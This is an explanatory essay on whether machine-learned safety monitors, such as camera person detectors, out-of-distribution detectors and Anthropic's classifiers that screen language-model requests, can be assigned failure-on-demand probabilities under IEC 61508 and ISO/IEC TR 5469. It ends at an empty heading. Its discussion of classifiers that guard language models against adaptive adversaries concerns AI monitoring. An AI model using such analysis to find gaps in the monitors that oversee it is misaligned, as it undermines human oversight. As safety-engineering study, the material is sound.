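# Can a machine-learned safety monitor be given a failure rate?

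## What is a learned safety monitor, and what would its failure rate be?

A safety monitor is a component that watches a system, or the inputs to a system, and triggers a protective action when it detects danger. A simple example is a light barrier that halts a robot when someone crosses the beam. Engineers in functional safety, the field that deals with such protective equipment, judge a device partly by the probability that it fails when it is needed. Companies and researchers now also build monitors from machine-learned models, some to detect people near machines and others to block dangerous requests to language models. Whether anyone can justify a failure probability for a learned monitor depends first on which event the probability refers to.

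### From a written rule to a set of examples

Engineers build a conventional monitor to a specification. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes a mobile robot that must not collide with a human. The designers turn that aim into a rule about quantities the robot can measure. The robot must compare its braking distance with the distance to any obstacle its laser senses, and brake in time. Anyone can read the rule, argue about it, and check the program against it.

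The rule treats a person and a pallet alike, which is fine for a slow platform in a factory. A car has to brake hard for a pedestrian but perhaps only ease off for another vehicle, and a simple laser reading does not distinguish the two. A camera image contains the information needed to distinguish them, but nobody knows how to write a rule that identifies a pedestrian from pixel values. So engineers collect labelled images and train a model on them. A monitor is learned if its behaviour comes from such training on data.

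Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* that machine learning is most useful where a full specification is impossible (their example is defining a human), and they conclude that the training data represent the specification. This is much weaker than a written rule, because a dataset gives the right answer only for the images in it, and the model's output for any other image depends on how it generalises. A tester can still check whether the model got a new image right, but has no statement of which images it will get right. Ferreira and colleagues give this as a reason why formal guarantees are unattainable.

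### Three learned monitors

Kurzidem and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems built a person detector for a robot arm in a production hall. Three ceiling cameras cover the area around the arm, and a trained object detector looks for people and for the automated vehicles that carry goods through the hall. The arm makes a safety stop if the detector finds a person, but keeps working if it finds only a vehicle. A conventional motion detector runs in parallel as a fallback.

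A second kind of monitor guards another model. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The paper's out-of-distribution detector, which flags inputs unlike the training data, computes four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. It rejects the image if any of the four falls in the extreme tail of the values found in training, for example the outermost 1%. None of these properties is specific to runways, so the detector relies on the assumption that a model does worse on images unlike those it learned from.

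The third kind screens text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that the AI company Anthropic developed to stop its language models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier that uses very little compute reads the model's internal activations while the model writes its reply. In a month of live traffic, it passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier, a small language model that uses more compute and that the company had trained further for the task. For those exchanges, a weighted average of the two classifiers' scores determines whether the system refuses.

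### Demands and the two ways of counting failures

A demand is an occasion when the monitor should act. A missed detection is a demand on which it fails to act, and a false alarm is the monitor acting when there is no danger.

For the robot arm, a demand occurs when a person enters the area, which is easy to recognise. For the out-of-distribution detector, someone must first decide what counts as a demand. Ferreira and colleagues stress that unfamiliar data can be safe and familiar data dangerous, and they would judge a monitor by whether it catches the model's wrong predictions. On that view, a strange image that the runway model handles correctly is not a demand, and rejecting it is a false alarm. Dario and colleagues score their monitors this way. For the language-model classifier, a demand is an exchange in which the model would otherwise give dangerous help.

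The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the base standard of functional safety, IEC 61508. Its volume of definitions, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), defines two measures of failure. The first, the probability of failure on demand (PFD), is the probability that a protective function fails when a demand occurs. The second is the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. According to HSE, the British regulator of workplace safety, the PFD applies to a function that has to act no more than once a year, which is called low-demand mode, and the hourly rate applies to one that has to act more often or continuously.

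If every missed demand counts as a hazardous event, multiplication connects the two:

hazard rate = demand rate × PFD

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) applies this to a driverless freight train. It assumes two obstacles or spells of degraded data a day and a probability of 0.0016 that one detection module misses. Multiplying these gives a hazard rate of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ an hour (the paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵, which does not follow from its inputs). Half as many obstacles would halve the hazard rate with no change to the detector.

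*Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* separates two meanings of PFD that are easy to confuse. For hardware, the average PFD in IEC 61508 is essentially the share of time the device is out of order, for instance because a part broke and nobody will notice before the next inspection. For software, each demand is more like a draw from an urn. The program is ready and runs, but with some constant probability the demand is one that it handles wrongly. A learned monitor runs on hardware, so it has a PFD in the first sense too, but the software PFD is the hard one to justify.

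### A press and a language model

Two cases will serve as running examples. In the first, a press stands behind a fence, and a learned camera monitor has to stop the press if a person is inside after the fence has failed. This happens about once in two years, so the demand rate is 0.5 a year and the monitor is in low-demand mode. Suppose the owner and the regulator can tolerate at most one missed stop in 1,000 years. Then

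0.5 × PFD ≤ 0.001 per year, so PFD ≤ 0.002.

The monitor may miss at most one demand in 500. Such a target is usually derived from the demand rate and the tolerable hazard rate. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* reproduces IEC guidance that uses this method to set the required probability of failure on demand (PFD). The PFD then determines which of the standard's four safety integrity levels the function needs.

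The figure of one in 1,000 years is a reasonable assumption. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) puts the maximum tolerable risk of death for workers in large British industrial plants at 10⁻³ a year and the target at 10⁻⁶. The press's target is lenient by that standard, although not every missed stop would kill someone.

The second case is a classifier like Anthropic's, which guards a language model against people who want it to fail. There is no demand rate to put into the formula, because these people choose when to make demands and how to word them, and they can try something else after a refusal. A PFD requires a stable distribution of demands, but here the distribution depends on the monitor.

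### The threshold

Most learned monitors compute a score, and somebody chooses the threshold at which the score triggers the action. Lowering the threshold makes the monitor act on weaker evidence, so it misses less but raises more false alarms. The same trained model therefore has a curve of miss rates, one for each threshold, and its owner can choose any of them, including zero, by accepting the false alarms that come with that rate.

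Dario and colleagues tested their runway model on 2,212 ordinary images, and it made an error on 20.2% of them. The out-of-distribution detector caught about a fifth of those errors, but it also wrongly rejected 15.0% of all images, meaning that the model had handled them correctly. Adding a monitor that checks the aircraft's position and another that reads the model's internal features raised the share of errors caught to just under half, but wrong rejections rose to 31.1% of all images. Under medium Gaussian noise, the model failed on 60.0% of the images. The out-of-distribution detector caught every failure, but it also rejected the other 40.0% of the images. The researchers reply that such heavy rejection is acceptable because this kind of corruption is rare in practice. They may be right, but a monitor that always rejects would also miss nothing, so the detector's miss rate of zero is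 no evidence that it can tell a bad image from a good one.

For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues set each main classifier's threshold so that it refuses 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, before comparing how well the classifiers resist attack. The finished system flagged 0.05% of queries in its month of live traffic from December 2025. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had raised the refusal rate by 0.38% on a sample of 5,000 conversations. Some of the flagged queries may have been dangerous, so the flag rate is an upper limit on false alarms as a share of traffic.

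There would be strong pressure to raise the threshold on the press's camera system. If the system judges ten frames a second and raises a false alarm on one frame in a million, it judges 36,000 frames an hour and stops the press needlessly about once every 28 hours of running. Over two years of continuous operation, that is about 630 false stops for one real demand. If a supplier quotes a PFD of 0.002 without the false-alarm rate, the figure may apply to a setting that no factory would keep.

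### Why accuracy on a test set is not a PFD

Kurzidem and colleagues tested their person detector on 2,520 frames in which they had marked 7,532 persons. The detector missed 1,897 of them, a miss rate of 0.2518. They required fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, so they propose combining successive frames. If a person counts as missed only when the detector misses that person in nine frames in a row, the probability of a miss is 0.2518⁹, or about 4 × 10⁻⁶, which is below 10⁻⁵.

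The left side is a probability for one stretch of nine frames and the right side is a frequency per hour, so comparing them requires a demand rate, which the paper does not give. If people entered the area ten times an hour, and each entry gave the detector one stretch of nine frames, the result would be 4 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, four times the limit. The multiplication also holds only if the nine frames fail independently, as Kurzidem and colleagues state. But a man bending down to tie his shoe looks much the same in all nine, so a detector that misses him in one frame is likely to miss him in the others. And if one detection in nine frames is enough to stop the machine, a false detection in any of the nine will stop it too.

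If 0.2518 were the monitor's PFD, the press would have a missed stop about every eight years, compared with about every 490,000 years for a PFD of 4 × 10⁻⁶. Both figures come from the same model and images and differ only in the unit counted. Neither is the PFD, because a demand on the press monitor is a whole event, in which someone gets past the failed fence and stays inside for some seconds or minutes. The monitor fails if it does not stop the press before the press can hurt that person. A test that measures the PFD has to count such events.

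The test inputs also have to come from the right population. For the PFD, that is the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs that the monitor meets in service. The Munich test set deliberately includes occluded people and people in full-body covering, which is sensible for finding weaknesses but makes the miss rate depend on the researchers' selection. An easy test set would understate the miss rate, and people would be less likely to notice the error.

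*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) notes that ordinary scores such as accuracy, precision and recall (the share of real objects that a detector finds) treat every perception error as equally hazardous. But some errors are harmless, as when a car's detector misses a parked van far down a side street. In the runway test, an image counted as an error if the predicted box overlapped the true runway by less than 70% on the researchers' measure, so some of the 20.2% may be boxes that were slightly off and would have done no harm. Harmless cases can also inflate a monitor's accuracy. A camera that correctly reports an empty press a million times has high accuracy, even though none of those cases was a demand.

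*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) starts with the safety requirement for a learned detector of signs for taxiing aircraft. The requirement comes from a fault tree, a diagram that traces how component failures combine into a hazardous event. It allows the detector 2 × 10⁻⁴ malfunctions per taxi operation, however many images the camera takes. The tree lists missing a sign and falsely confirming one as separate failures.

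How engineers treat these numbers depends on whether a failure is random or systematic. A random failure is a hardware failure that occurs at an unpredictable time because of wear or another physical process. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a fault in specification, design, data or manufacture. In the ISO wording that IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure* reproduces, it occurs with probability 1 when certain conditions hold. Missing the man with the shoelace is a systematic failure, because the same trained model will miss him again whenever it is given the same image. Chance enters only through which demands happen to arrive. For software in general, *Qualitative Considerations* allows that chance to be modelled as a constant probability per demand, but IEC's position in the 2010 standard is that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified".

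## Why do safety standards give hardware a failure rate and software none?

Until the 1980s, engineers built the logic of protective systems from relays, whose behaviour they could trace on a wiring diagram. When programmable controllers arrived, many safety specialists doubted that they belonged in such systems, because a software fault can stay hidden for a long time before an unusual operating condition triggers it. *Functional Safety*, a course text (Lundteigen, 2026), describes industry's response, the standard IEC 61508, first published in 1998. The standard allows programmable equipment if engineers calculate a failure probability for the hardware and show how carefully they specified, wrote and checked the software.

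### From a hazard to a safety integrity level

IEC 61508 divides the life of a protective system into 16 phases, and the first few concern only the danger. Engineers define the equipment that needs protection, which in the running example is the press and its ordinary controls, but not the camera monitor. Then they look for ways it could hurt someone. One common method is the hazard and operability study, in which designers, operators and maintenance staff together combine each property of the process with guidewords such as "none", "more" or "late". For the press, "late" might lead them to consider a gate that locks only after the press has begun to move.

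Next they estimate how often each hazardous event would happen without the protective function, and divide that by the tolerable frequency to get the risk reduction factor. For the press, the event would happen once in two years and the tolerable frequency is once in 1,000 years, so the factor is 500. If the camera monitor has to provide all of that reduction, its PFD can be at most 1/500, the same 0.002 as before.

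Engineers can also split the factor between several safeguards. In Lundteigen's example, a tank's pressure exceeds its design limit once in five years, but the tolerable rate is once in 10,000 years, so the factor is 2,000. One function with a PFD of 5 × 10⁻⁴ would achieve it, and so would a function with a PFD of 10⁻² backed by an independent safeguard that fails five times in 100.

The required PFD, or the required hourly rate for a function that acts more often than once a year, determines the safety integrity level (SIL):

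| SIL | Low demand: average PFD | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The press monitor needs SIL 2. The two columns roughly agree where they meet, at one demand a year. At that rate, a function with a PFD of 0.01 lets through 0.01 hazardous events a year, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ an hour. Both figures lie at the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2.

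Peter Ladkin, a specialist in the safety of computer systems, explains in *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* that the lower limits in the table are the lowest failure rates anyone may claim. They do not require a SIL 4 function to fail at least once in 100,000 demands, as a literal reading of the last row would suggest. In the hourly column, the limit is one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. The systems concerned generally operate for far less time than that, so the strictest figures come from calculation, even for hardware. Lundteigen notes that some industries rule out SIL 4 as unrealistic, while many railway signalling functions depend on it.

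Once the SIL is fixed, it determines how many hardware faults the function must survive. Under one of the standard's two routes, a SIL 3 function must keep working after any single fault, while a low-demand SIL 2 function need not. The calculated PFD must fall within the band for that SIL. Developers must also take measures against systematic faults, and these measures become stricter as the SIL rises.

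### The calculation for hardware

In a single device that sits idle until a demand comes, built-in diagnostics reveal some dangerous failures at once. The others go unnoticed until the next proof test, a scheduled check that the device still works. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd*, also by Ladkin, explains that a device with an unnoticed failure is out of action from the moment it fails until the test finds the fault and someone repairs it.

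Let λ be the rate of undetected dangerous failures and T the time between tests. If λT is small, the probability of a failure during one interval is about λT. The failure is equally likely to come at any point in the interval, so on average it leaves the device dead for half of it. The share of time out of action is then

PFD ≈ λT × ½ = λT/2.

With 10⁻⁶ undetected dangerous failures per hour and a test once a year (every 8,760 hours), the PFD is 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 = 0.0044, which is within SIL 2. This is the average over the year, during which the probability climbs from almost zero just after one test to about 0.0088 just before the next. Repair time hardly matters here, since an eight-hour repair would add only 8 × 10⁻⁶ to the PFD.

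A figure of 0.0044 is in the right band but too high for the press, because the owner and the regulator agreed on a limit of 0.002. The cheapest remedy is to test more often. Monthly testing lowers the figure to about 0.0004, which leaves about 0.0016 for everything else that could make the monitor miss a person.

More testing helps only against failures that a test can reveal. Suppose the trained model cannot recognise someone who is kneeling. A technician who tests the monitor each month by walking upright past the camera will trigger a stop every time and never find the fault. The fault was present from the first day and will not be repaired, so it adds nothing to the failure rate λ and the formula leaves it out.

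Engineers get λ from records of how similar devices have failed. Abrahamsen and Røed (2010) give the oil-industry example of a function that shuts off a well on the sea bed. The calculated PFDs of its components range from 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ for a duplicated hydraulic valve to 1.18 × 10⁻³ for a single relay, and together they give the whole function 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, which is within SIL 3. Abrahamsen and Røed do not think this is enough to award SIL 3. The calculation is based on assumptions, including that the subcontractors know Norwegian waters, but in their example the subcontractor is new, some of the equipment is new and the crew has never carried out some of the operations. The paper proposes grading such uncertainties in a workshop and, if necessary, refusing the SIL even though the calculated PFD is within its range.

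The criticism of hardware failure rates is fair, but hardware does have failures that can be counted. Ten thousand relays of one type fail at different times, and their average time to failure helps predict when the next relay will fail. Software lacks this variation because every copy of a program contains the same faults.

### What software gets instead

IEC 61508 grades software by its systematic capability, on a scale from 1 to 4 that matches the SILs. Software with a systematic capability of 2 may serve in a SIL 2 function. Developers earn the grade by using prescribed techniques, which the draft scope in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3* describes as "graded against the required systematic capability". Voting on this third edition of the standard closed on 13 November 2026. Its changes include a clearer distinction between the SIL that a function requires and the systematic capability that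 its developers have achieved (IEC, 2026).

The standard lists the techniques in tables with a row for each technique and a column for each SIL. Lundteigen reproduces part of the table for programming languages. At every SIL, the standard highly recommends a strongly typed language, in which the compiler can catch many misuses of data. It makes no recommendation about systematic checks of error-prone parts of the language at SIL 1 and 2, but highly recommends them at SIL 3 and 4. "Highly recommended" means that developers who leave the technique out have to explain why.

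Manufacturers turn the tables into house rules. ABB, which makes industrial controllers, lets its customers program safety functions up to SIL 3 in a text language, but without loops. Its graphical language for step-by-step sequences is available only up to SIL 2. Independent assessors spot-check the documents and question the staff. At no stage does anyone convert the completed checklist into a probability of failure. (The seventh part of the standard describes statistical testing in an annex, as a separate technique.)

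Cars and aircraft follow the same pattern. Under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard, manufacturers grade functions by automotive safety integrity levels. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, explains that software developers meet higher levels by using more rigorous techniques, as they do under IEC 61508.

The aviation guideline for software, DO-178C, goes further and deliberately avoids failure probabilities, according to *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, by Ganesh Pai at NASA's Ames Research Center. The severity of a failure's effects determines both the level of rigour for development and a numerical limit on how often the failure may occur. For a failure with minor effects, the limit is 10⁻³ per flight hour. But only hardware has to meet a share of that limit. When engineers draw the fault tree to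 check it, recommended practice is to leave out software errors, which has the same effect on the arithmetic as giving them a probability of zero.

### Do the techniques deliver the failure probability?

Critics of this practice object that no data show that software written to the SIL 2 column fails on between one in 100 and one in 1,000 demands. The tables don't include failure counts for programs written with and without each technique. In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe (2020), one at the railway manufacturer Siemens Mobility and the other at the certification company TÜV Rheinland, describe the usual view that complying with the software requirements reduces systematic errors to an acceptable level. They give no measurement to support it.

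Lundteigen argues in defence that a PFD does little to help someone choose a programming language or organise a review. The PFD also leaves out some kinds of failure, and depends on uncertain data and on assumptions about how well tests and diagnostics work. The SIL helps engineers match their effort to the danger, and the rules on working methods are meant to keep the effect of systematic faults negligible relative to the SIL.

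This is a sensible way to direct effort, since an automatic check for misused variables finds real mistakes even if no one knows by what factor it reduces the PFD. But the word "negligible" implies a quantity. If the press's target is 0.002, its software would count as negligible at a PFD of perhaps 0.0002, or one missed stop in 5,000 demands. A completed checklist doesn't show whether the software's PFD is 0.0002 or 0.02, and a PFD of 0.02 would put the press at ten times its target.

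Service records could in principle provide a failure rate for software, since plant operators already classify the failures they log as random or systematic. But a function with a PFD of 0.0002 and one demand a year fails on average once in 5,000 years. A thousand plants running identical software would together have about one failure every five years, and operators would have to start counting again after every software update.

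This defence is weaker for a trained network, because most of the prescribed techniques examine the program text. Khlaaf writes that the design of a machine-learned model determines how it learns but not what it learns. A reviewer can approve every line of the code that loads and multiplies the press monitor's weights and still not know whether the monitor will recognise a kneeling man. Khlaaf adds that static analysis, formal verification and comprehensive testing do not carry over to such models, and that replacements are missing or unfinished.

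### Can a program that never varies have a failure probability?

If the checklist cannot supply a failure rate, one could try to measure it. But IEC 61508 classes all software failures as systematic, and some engineers conclude that statistics do not apply to them.

Khlaaf argues for a version of this view with AI in mind. Hardware methods start from measured failure rates of parts, such as the mean time between failures. Software fails because of faults in its design. For example, two threads of a program may change a shared variable at the same moment because the designer forgot to prevent it. Khlaaf holds that trying to measure software safety through random failures is technically infeasible and does little to uncover these design faults. A focus on parts also overlooks accidents in which every part worked as intended. In Khlaaf's view, machine learning makes these problems worse because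 the models are large and behave non-deterministically.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, two researchers in software reliability, take the opposite side, as does Ladkin. They agree that software failures are systematic. Ladkin's point is that the process that presents the inputs may well be random, so that someone who watches from outside sees failures at random. For a fixed model, Pai gives the corresponding definition, which for demands on a safety monitor becomes

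PFD = Σₓ F(x) · Pr(x).

The sum runs over all possible demands x. F(x) is 1 if the monitor misses that demand and 0 if it acts, and Pr(x) is the probability that a demand is x. The program or the trained weights determine F, so all the randomness comes from Pr, the operational profile.

Suppose the press monitor misses everyone who kneels and catches everyone else. In a plant where one intruder in 1,000 kneels, its PFD is 0.001, which meets the target of 0.002. In another plant, fitters get past the fence to clear scrap from under the tool, and one in 20 kneels. There the same software has a PFD of 0.05, which is 25 times the target. A PFD quoted for a learned monitor is therefore incomplete unless the supplier also names the profile.

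Ladkin also explains why this figure does not fit the standard's low-demand column, where only time out of action is counted. A program that restarts between widely spaced demands is always ready to run, so its average PFD in that sense is zero, however often it gives the wrong answer. The high-demand column does not have this problem, because if software failures occur independently at a constant average rate, that rate is the quantity the standard limits.

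Khlaaf's point about non-deterministic behaviour is no reason to deny a trained model a PFD. Once training has stopped, a network gives identical outputs for identical inputs, so a fixed image classifier fits the definition as well as any other program. If a language model picks its words partly by chance, F(x) becomes a probability between 0 and 1, and the sum still gives a PFD.

Feasibility is harder to judge. Nobody can compute the sum exactly, because that would require listing every image the press camera might record, with its probability. But the sum can be estimated by sampling demands from the right profile and counting the misses. The press supplies only one real demand in two years, so the sample would have to be staged intrusions, and someone would have to argue that these resemble real ones. This is a practical problem whose size varies from case to case. The classifier that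 guards a language model has no fixed Pr to sample from, because its users adapt to it.

Khlaaf is right that a failure rate can hide a fault. A PFD of 0.001 doesn't show that the monitor misses people who are kneeling. It also hides who bears the risk, since the PFD is 1 for a fitter who always kneels. Developers need to look for such cases. Having found this one, they would add images of kneeling people and retrain, which produces a new F. Ladkin treats a corrected program as a new item, so the earlier failure count no longer applies as it stands.

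A failure rate is still needed. Khlaaf's own framework scores each risk as the severity of a hazard multiplied by its probability, and leaves how to determine that probability to future research. Khlaaf also wants developers to write down the operational design domain, meaning the conditions the system is designed for. If they added how often each condition occurs, they would have the start of an operational profile. Littlewood, Strigini and Ladkin have the better argument, that a fixed model can have a failure probability, but this doesn't settle whether anyone can estimate it closely enough for a given monitor.

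### Two attempts to use hardware-style numbers

Henrik Putzer, a software engineer at the Bavarian research institute fortiss, proposed in 2019 giving AI components their own rate, λAI. Braband and Schäbe report that it resembles the hazard rate of functional safety but that Putzer gives no concise definition. A relay's λ is the number of breakdowns per hour across many relays under stated conditions. A definition of λAI would have to specify what counts as a failure, on which inputs, and how many of those inputs arrive in an hour. Without these details, two laboratories could test the same network and correctly report rates a thousand times apart.

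Braband and Schäbe suggest giving the model part of the budget for dangerous random failures. For the press, with monthly hardware tests, the model's share could be up to 0.0016. They argue that AI software, unlike ordinary software, behaves randomly, but a network with fixed weights does not. Ladkin's reasoning still supports the proposal, because the demands are random whichever kind of software receives them.

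Braband and Schäbe illustrate the idea with a system that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by one measurement, which follows a bell curve for each kind. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the "left" objects average 0 and the "right" ones 6, both with a standard deviation of 1, and that the dividing line is at 3. A "left" object then falls on the wrong side with probability 0.00135. If the true standard deviation is 1.2, the probability is 0.0062, more than four times as high. Braband and Schäbe call their example academic because it assumes that the engineer knows the true shape of the distribution, and they point out that even then the averages and spreads have to be estimated from samples. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of images of people in a press.

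*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* contains a more complete attempt. Contrary to usual practice, Pai puts the learned detector for "no entry" signs into the fault tree as an event with its own probability, and justifies this by the definition of PFD above. The allowance is the 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation given earlier.

The detector looks at 12 images of each sign, and the system confirms the sign if the detector finds it in at least six. Seven misses therefore lose the sign. If each image fails independently with probability p, the probability of losing the sign is

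P(at least 7 misses in 12) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result equals the allowance at p ≈ 0.124. Pai sets the requirement a little lower, at 0.1, which gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵. A detector that misses one image in ten would thus be good enough for a target of one missed sign in 5,000.

But the 12 images show the same sign from nearly the same place. An aircraft taxiing at the maximum 15.4 metres a second needs about 66 metres to stop, given three seconds for the pilot to react and the assumed braking power. The system has to detect signs from 85 metres away, which leaves about 1.2 seconds for all 12 images. As with the person detector's nine frames, the system's failures on these images are unlikely to be independent.

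Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent and describes the two extremes. At best the detector is right on every image and the system always confirms the sign. At worst it fails consistently and the system always rejects it. Pai argues that random behaviour lies between these, and that the requirements therefore meet the safety target by construction. This does not follow for the requirement of 0.1 per image, because the same miss rate is compatible with very different outcomes:

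| How the missed images are distributed | Images missed | Signs missed |
|---|---|---|
| No sign loses more than two of its 12 images | 10% | 0 |
| Each image fails independently | 10% | 0.005% |
| One sign in ten loses all 12 images | 10% | 10% |

The allowance is 0.02%. In the last row the detector satisfies the requirement per image and exceeds the allowance 500 times over.

Pai responds to the independence problem by saying that the calculation only sets requirements, and that whoever verifies the system must use realistic, correlated image sequences. The requirements also still include the original limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. Separating requirements from verification is sound, but it means that 0.1 is a design aim and that meeting it does not show that the detector is safe. The analysis also assumes that the camera works and that no other objects resemble the sign. It leaves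 out false detections in individual images, and Pai concedes that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

Pai calculates that with 26,393 independent images, the measured miss rate per image would have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being more than 0.012 from the true rate. Since images from the same approach are not independent, a cautious tester would take one image from each of 26,393 approaches. Even then, the test would only measure the miss rate per image, and checking the limit on missed signs requires testing whole approaches.

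## What do standards and regulators allow a learned component to do?

The calculations by Pai and by Braband and Schäbe are proposals, and the current standard offers little help to a certifier who wants to accept one. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, still in force in December 2026, lists artificial intelligence in its table of software architecture techniques, but only for correcting faults in a running system. The standard is neutral about this use at SIL 1 and advises against it from SIL 2 upwards. Recognising a person in a camera image is a different task, so the table entry neither clearly rules out the press monitor nor permits it.

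ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in January 2024, covers the subject at length. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). According to TR 5469, mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and some forbid it. A technical report contains guidance but no requirements, so no supplier can claim to comply with it. It may still matter in a legal dispute. Ladkin (2024) observes in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that courts look to IEC documents to learn how the profession thinks things should be done, whether or not the clauses are mandatory.

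### Classes and usage levels

TR 5469 grades AI in safety systems by how far known methods can assure the technology and by how much the safety function depends on it.

An element is Class I if developers can build and review it under existing functional safety standards. It is Class II if those standards are not enough but developers can identify further methods, such as additional tests, that achieve the necessary risk reduction. It is Class III if no such methods can be found. One device can contain elements of different classes. In the press monitor, the C++ library that multiplies the network's weights can be Class I, because reviewers can examine it like any other program, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

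There are six usage levels. The examples below apply their definitions to the press:

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can decide automatically | A network stops the press when it sees a person |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot decide automatically | A network tells maintenance staff that the lens is dirty |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool writes the program that stops the press |
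| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | An AI tool writes the display that explains a stop |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A network warns people who come near the fence, so demands become rarer |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated from it | A network counts finished parts on an isolated computer |

The class and the level together determine what a developer may rely on:

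| | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Existing standards | An appropriate set of requirements, drawn from existing standards and AI-specific methods | No suitable set of properties and methods known in 2024 |
| D | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

At levels A1 to C, training must end before the system enters service. Only a level D component may keep learning. A supplier therefore could not let the press monitor learn from each day's images, even if this improved it on average. TR 5469 explains that every such change moves the model away from its tested behaviour.

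The press monitor is clearly at level A1. Its class is harder to decide, because the definitions of Class II and Class III depend on whether adequate methods exist, and two competent assessors could disagree about that. The table's entry for Class III is nearly a tautology, since the class contains whatever lacks adequate methods. A network can move from Class III to Class II without a change to its weights if someone finds a convincing way to test it. Under TR 5469, a model whose behaviour people could explain completely would, in theory, count as Class I.

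An owner who cannot justify Class II could fit a light curtain that achieves the full risk reduction factor of 500 by itself, and keep the camera only to warn people. This moves the camera to level C, which includes AI that provides extra risk reduction and whose failure does not make the risk unacceptable. TR 5469 suggests this kind of redesign when engineers have no reliable way to judge test results. The table still lists no methods for a Class III element at level C, but the network would no longer have to achieve a PFD of 0.002.

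The level of a monitor that checks another model depends on what happens after it flags an input. If the runway detector's rejections were only logged, it would be at A2. If the aircraft automatically discarded the rejected images and its safety depended on that, A1 would be more appropriate. TR 5469 warns that the assessment of a diagnostic function can change with how critical the diagnosis is.

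The classifier that guards a language model fits the scheme less well. TR 5469 concerns safety functions for equipment such as machines, vehicles and plants, and a chatbot has no obvious counterpart to the press. By analogy, the classifier is at A1 because it refuses requests automatically. Class II would require methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction, but nobody has agreed how much that is for dangerous requests, so Class III is the safer assumption.

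### What the testing clauses require

A developer arguing for Class II will rely mostly on the verification clauses. These start from the hazard analysis and cover whether the test data include every dangerous scenario in it, include the reasonable variations of each scenario, and are numerous and diverse enough. They also cover whether the model gives stable results when an input changes in a way that a person would consider unimportant.

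For the press, asking the first question would identify the fitters who kneel to clear scrap, but only if someone had listed them as a hazard. The second calls for examples of people kneeling in different clothes, at different distances and partly behind the tool. The last would show whether the monitor detects a kneeling man under one lamp but misses him under another. Asking these questions reveals faults that an average miss rate hides, which was Khlaaf's main concern, but the answers depend on how complete the hazard analysis is.

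TR 5469 also describes a difficulty that mostly doesn't arise in conventional software. An engineer who adds a check for a particular hazard to an ordinary program can test that check separately. Adding images of kneeling people to a network's training data may improve its detection of kneeling people, do nothing, or make the network worse at something else, so the developer has to repeat the tests for all the hazards after each round of training.

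The Bureau of Indian Standards text allows more use of statistics than IEC 61508's rules for software. For example, it derives the size of the test database for detecting humans from the target failure rate and a confidence interval. If developers cannot prove that a core function behaves correctly, they derive an acceptable failure rate for it from the goals for the whole system and justify that rate. Accuracy alone is not enough. Under clause 10.2.5, tests can give a statistical confidence interval on the maximum error for a stated distribution of inputs, but not a hard upper limit on the error rate. This assumes that the test data resemble the inputs the system receives in service.

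The same clause recommends that developers include rare but serious events more often than they really occur, in proportion to their risk. Suppose one intruder in 1,000 kneels, but the supplier makes the actor kneel in 200 of 1,000 staged intrusions. A monitor that misses everyone who kneels and nobody else will fail in 20% of the trials, although its PFD is only 0.001. To recover the PFD, the tester has to weight each kneeling trial by 0.001/0.2 = 0.005, which gives 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.001. The clause does not include this correction. Without it, the extra kneeling trials help find the fault, but the resulting failure rate can't be used as a PFD.

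None of this gives a learned model a SIL. The clauses contain no failure-rate bands and no minimum number of tests, and 95% appears only as an example of a confidence level. They also don't specify which statistical result would justify a particular SIL. Clause 10.2.5 ends by allowing statistical information in the justification of Class II and even Class III technologies, which is hard to reconcile with the table, where Class III has no adequate methods. The most natural reading is that statistics can support the argument for a Class III component but are not sufficient on their own.

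### Does this picture fit every AI system?

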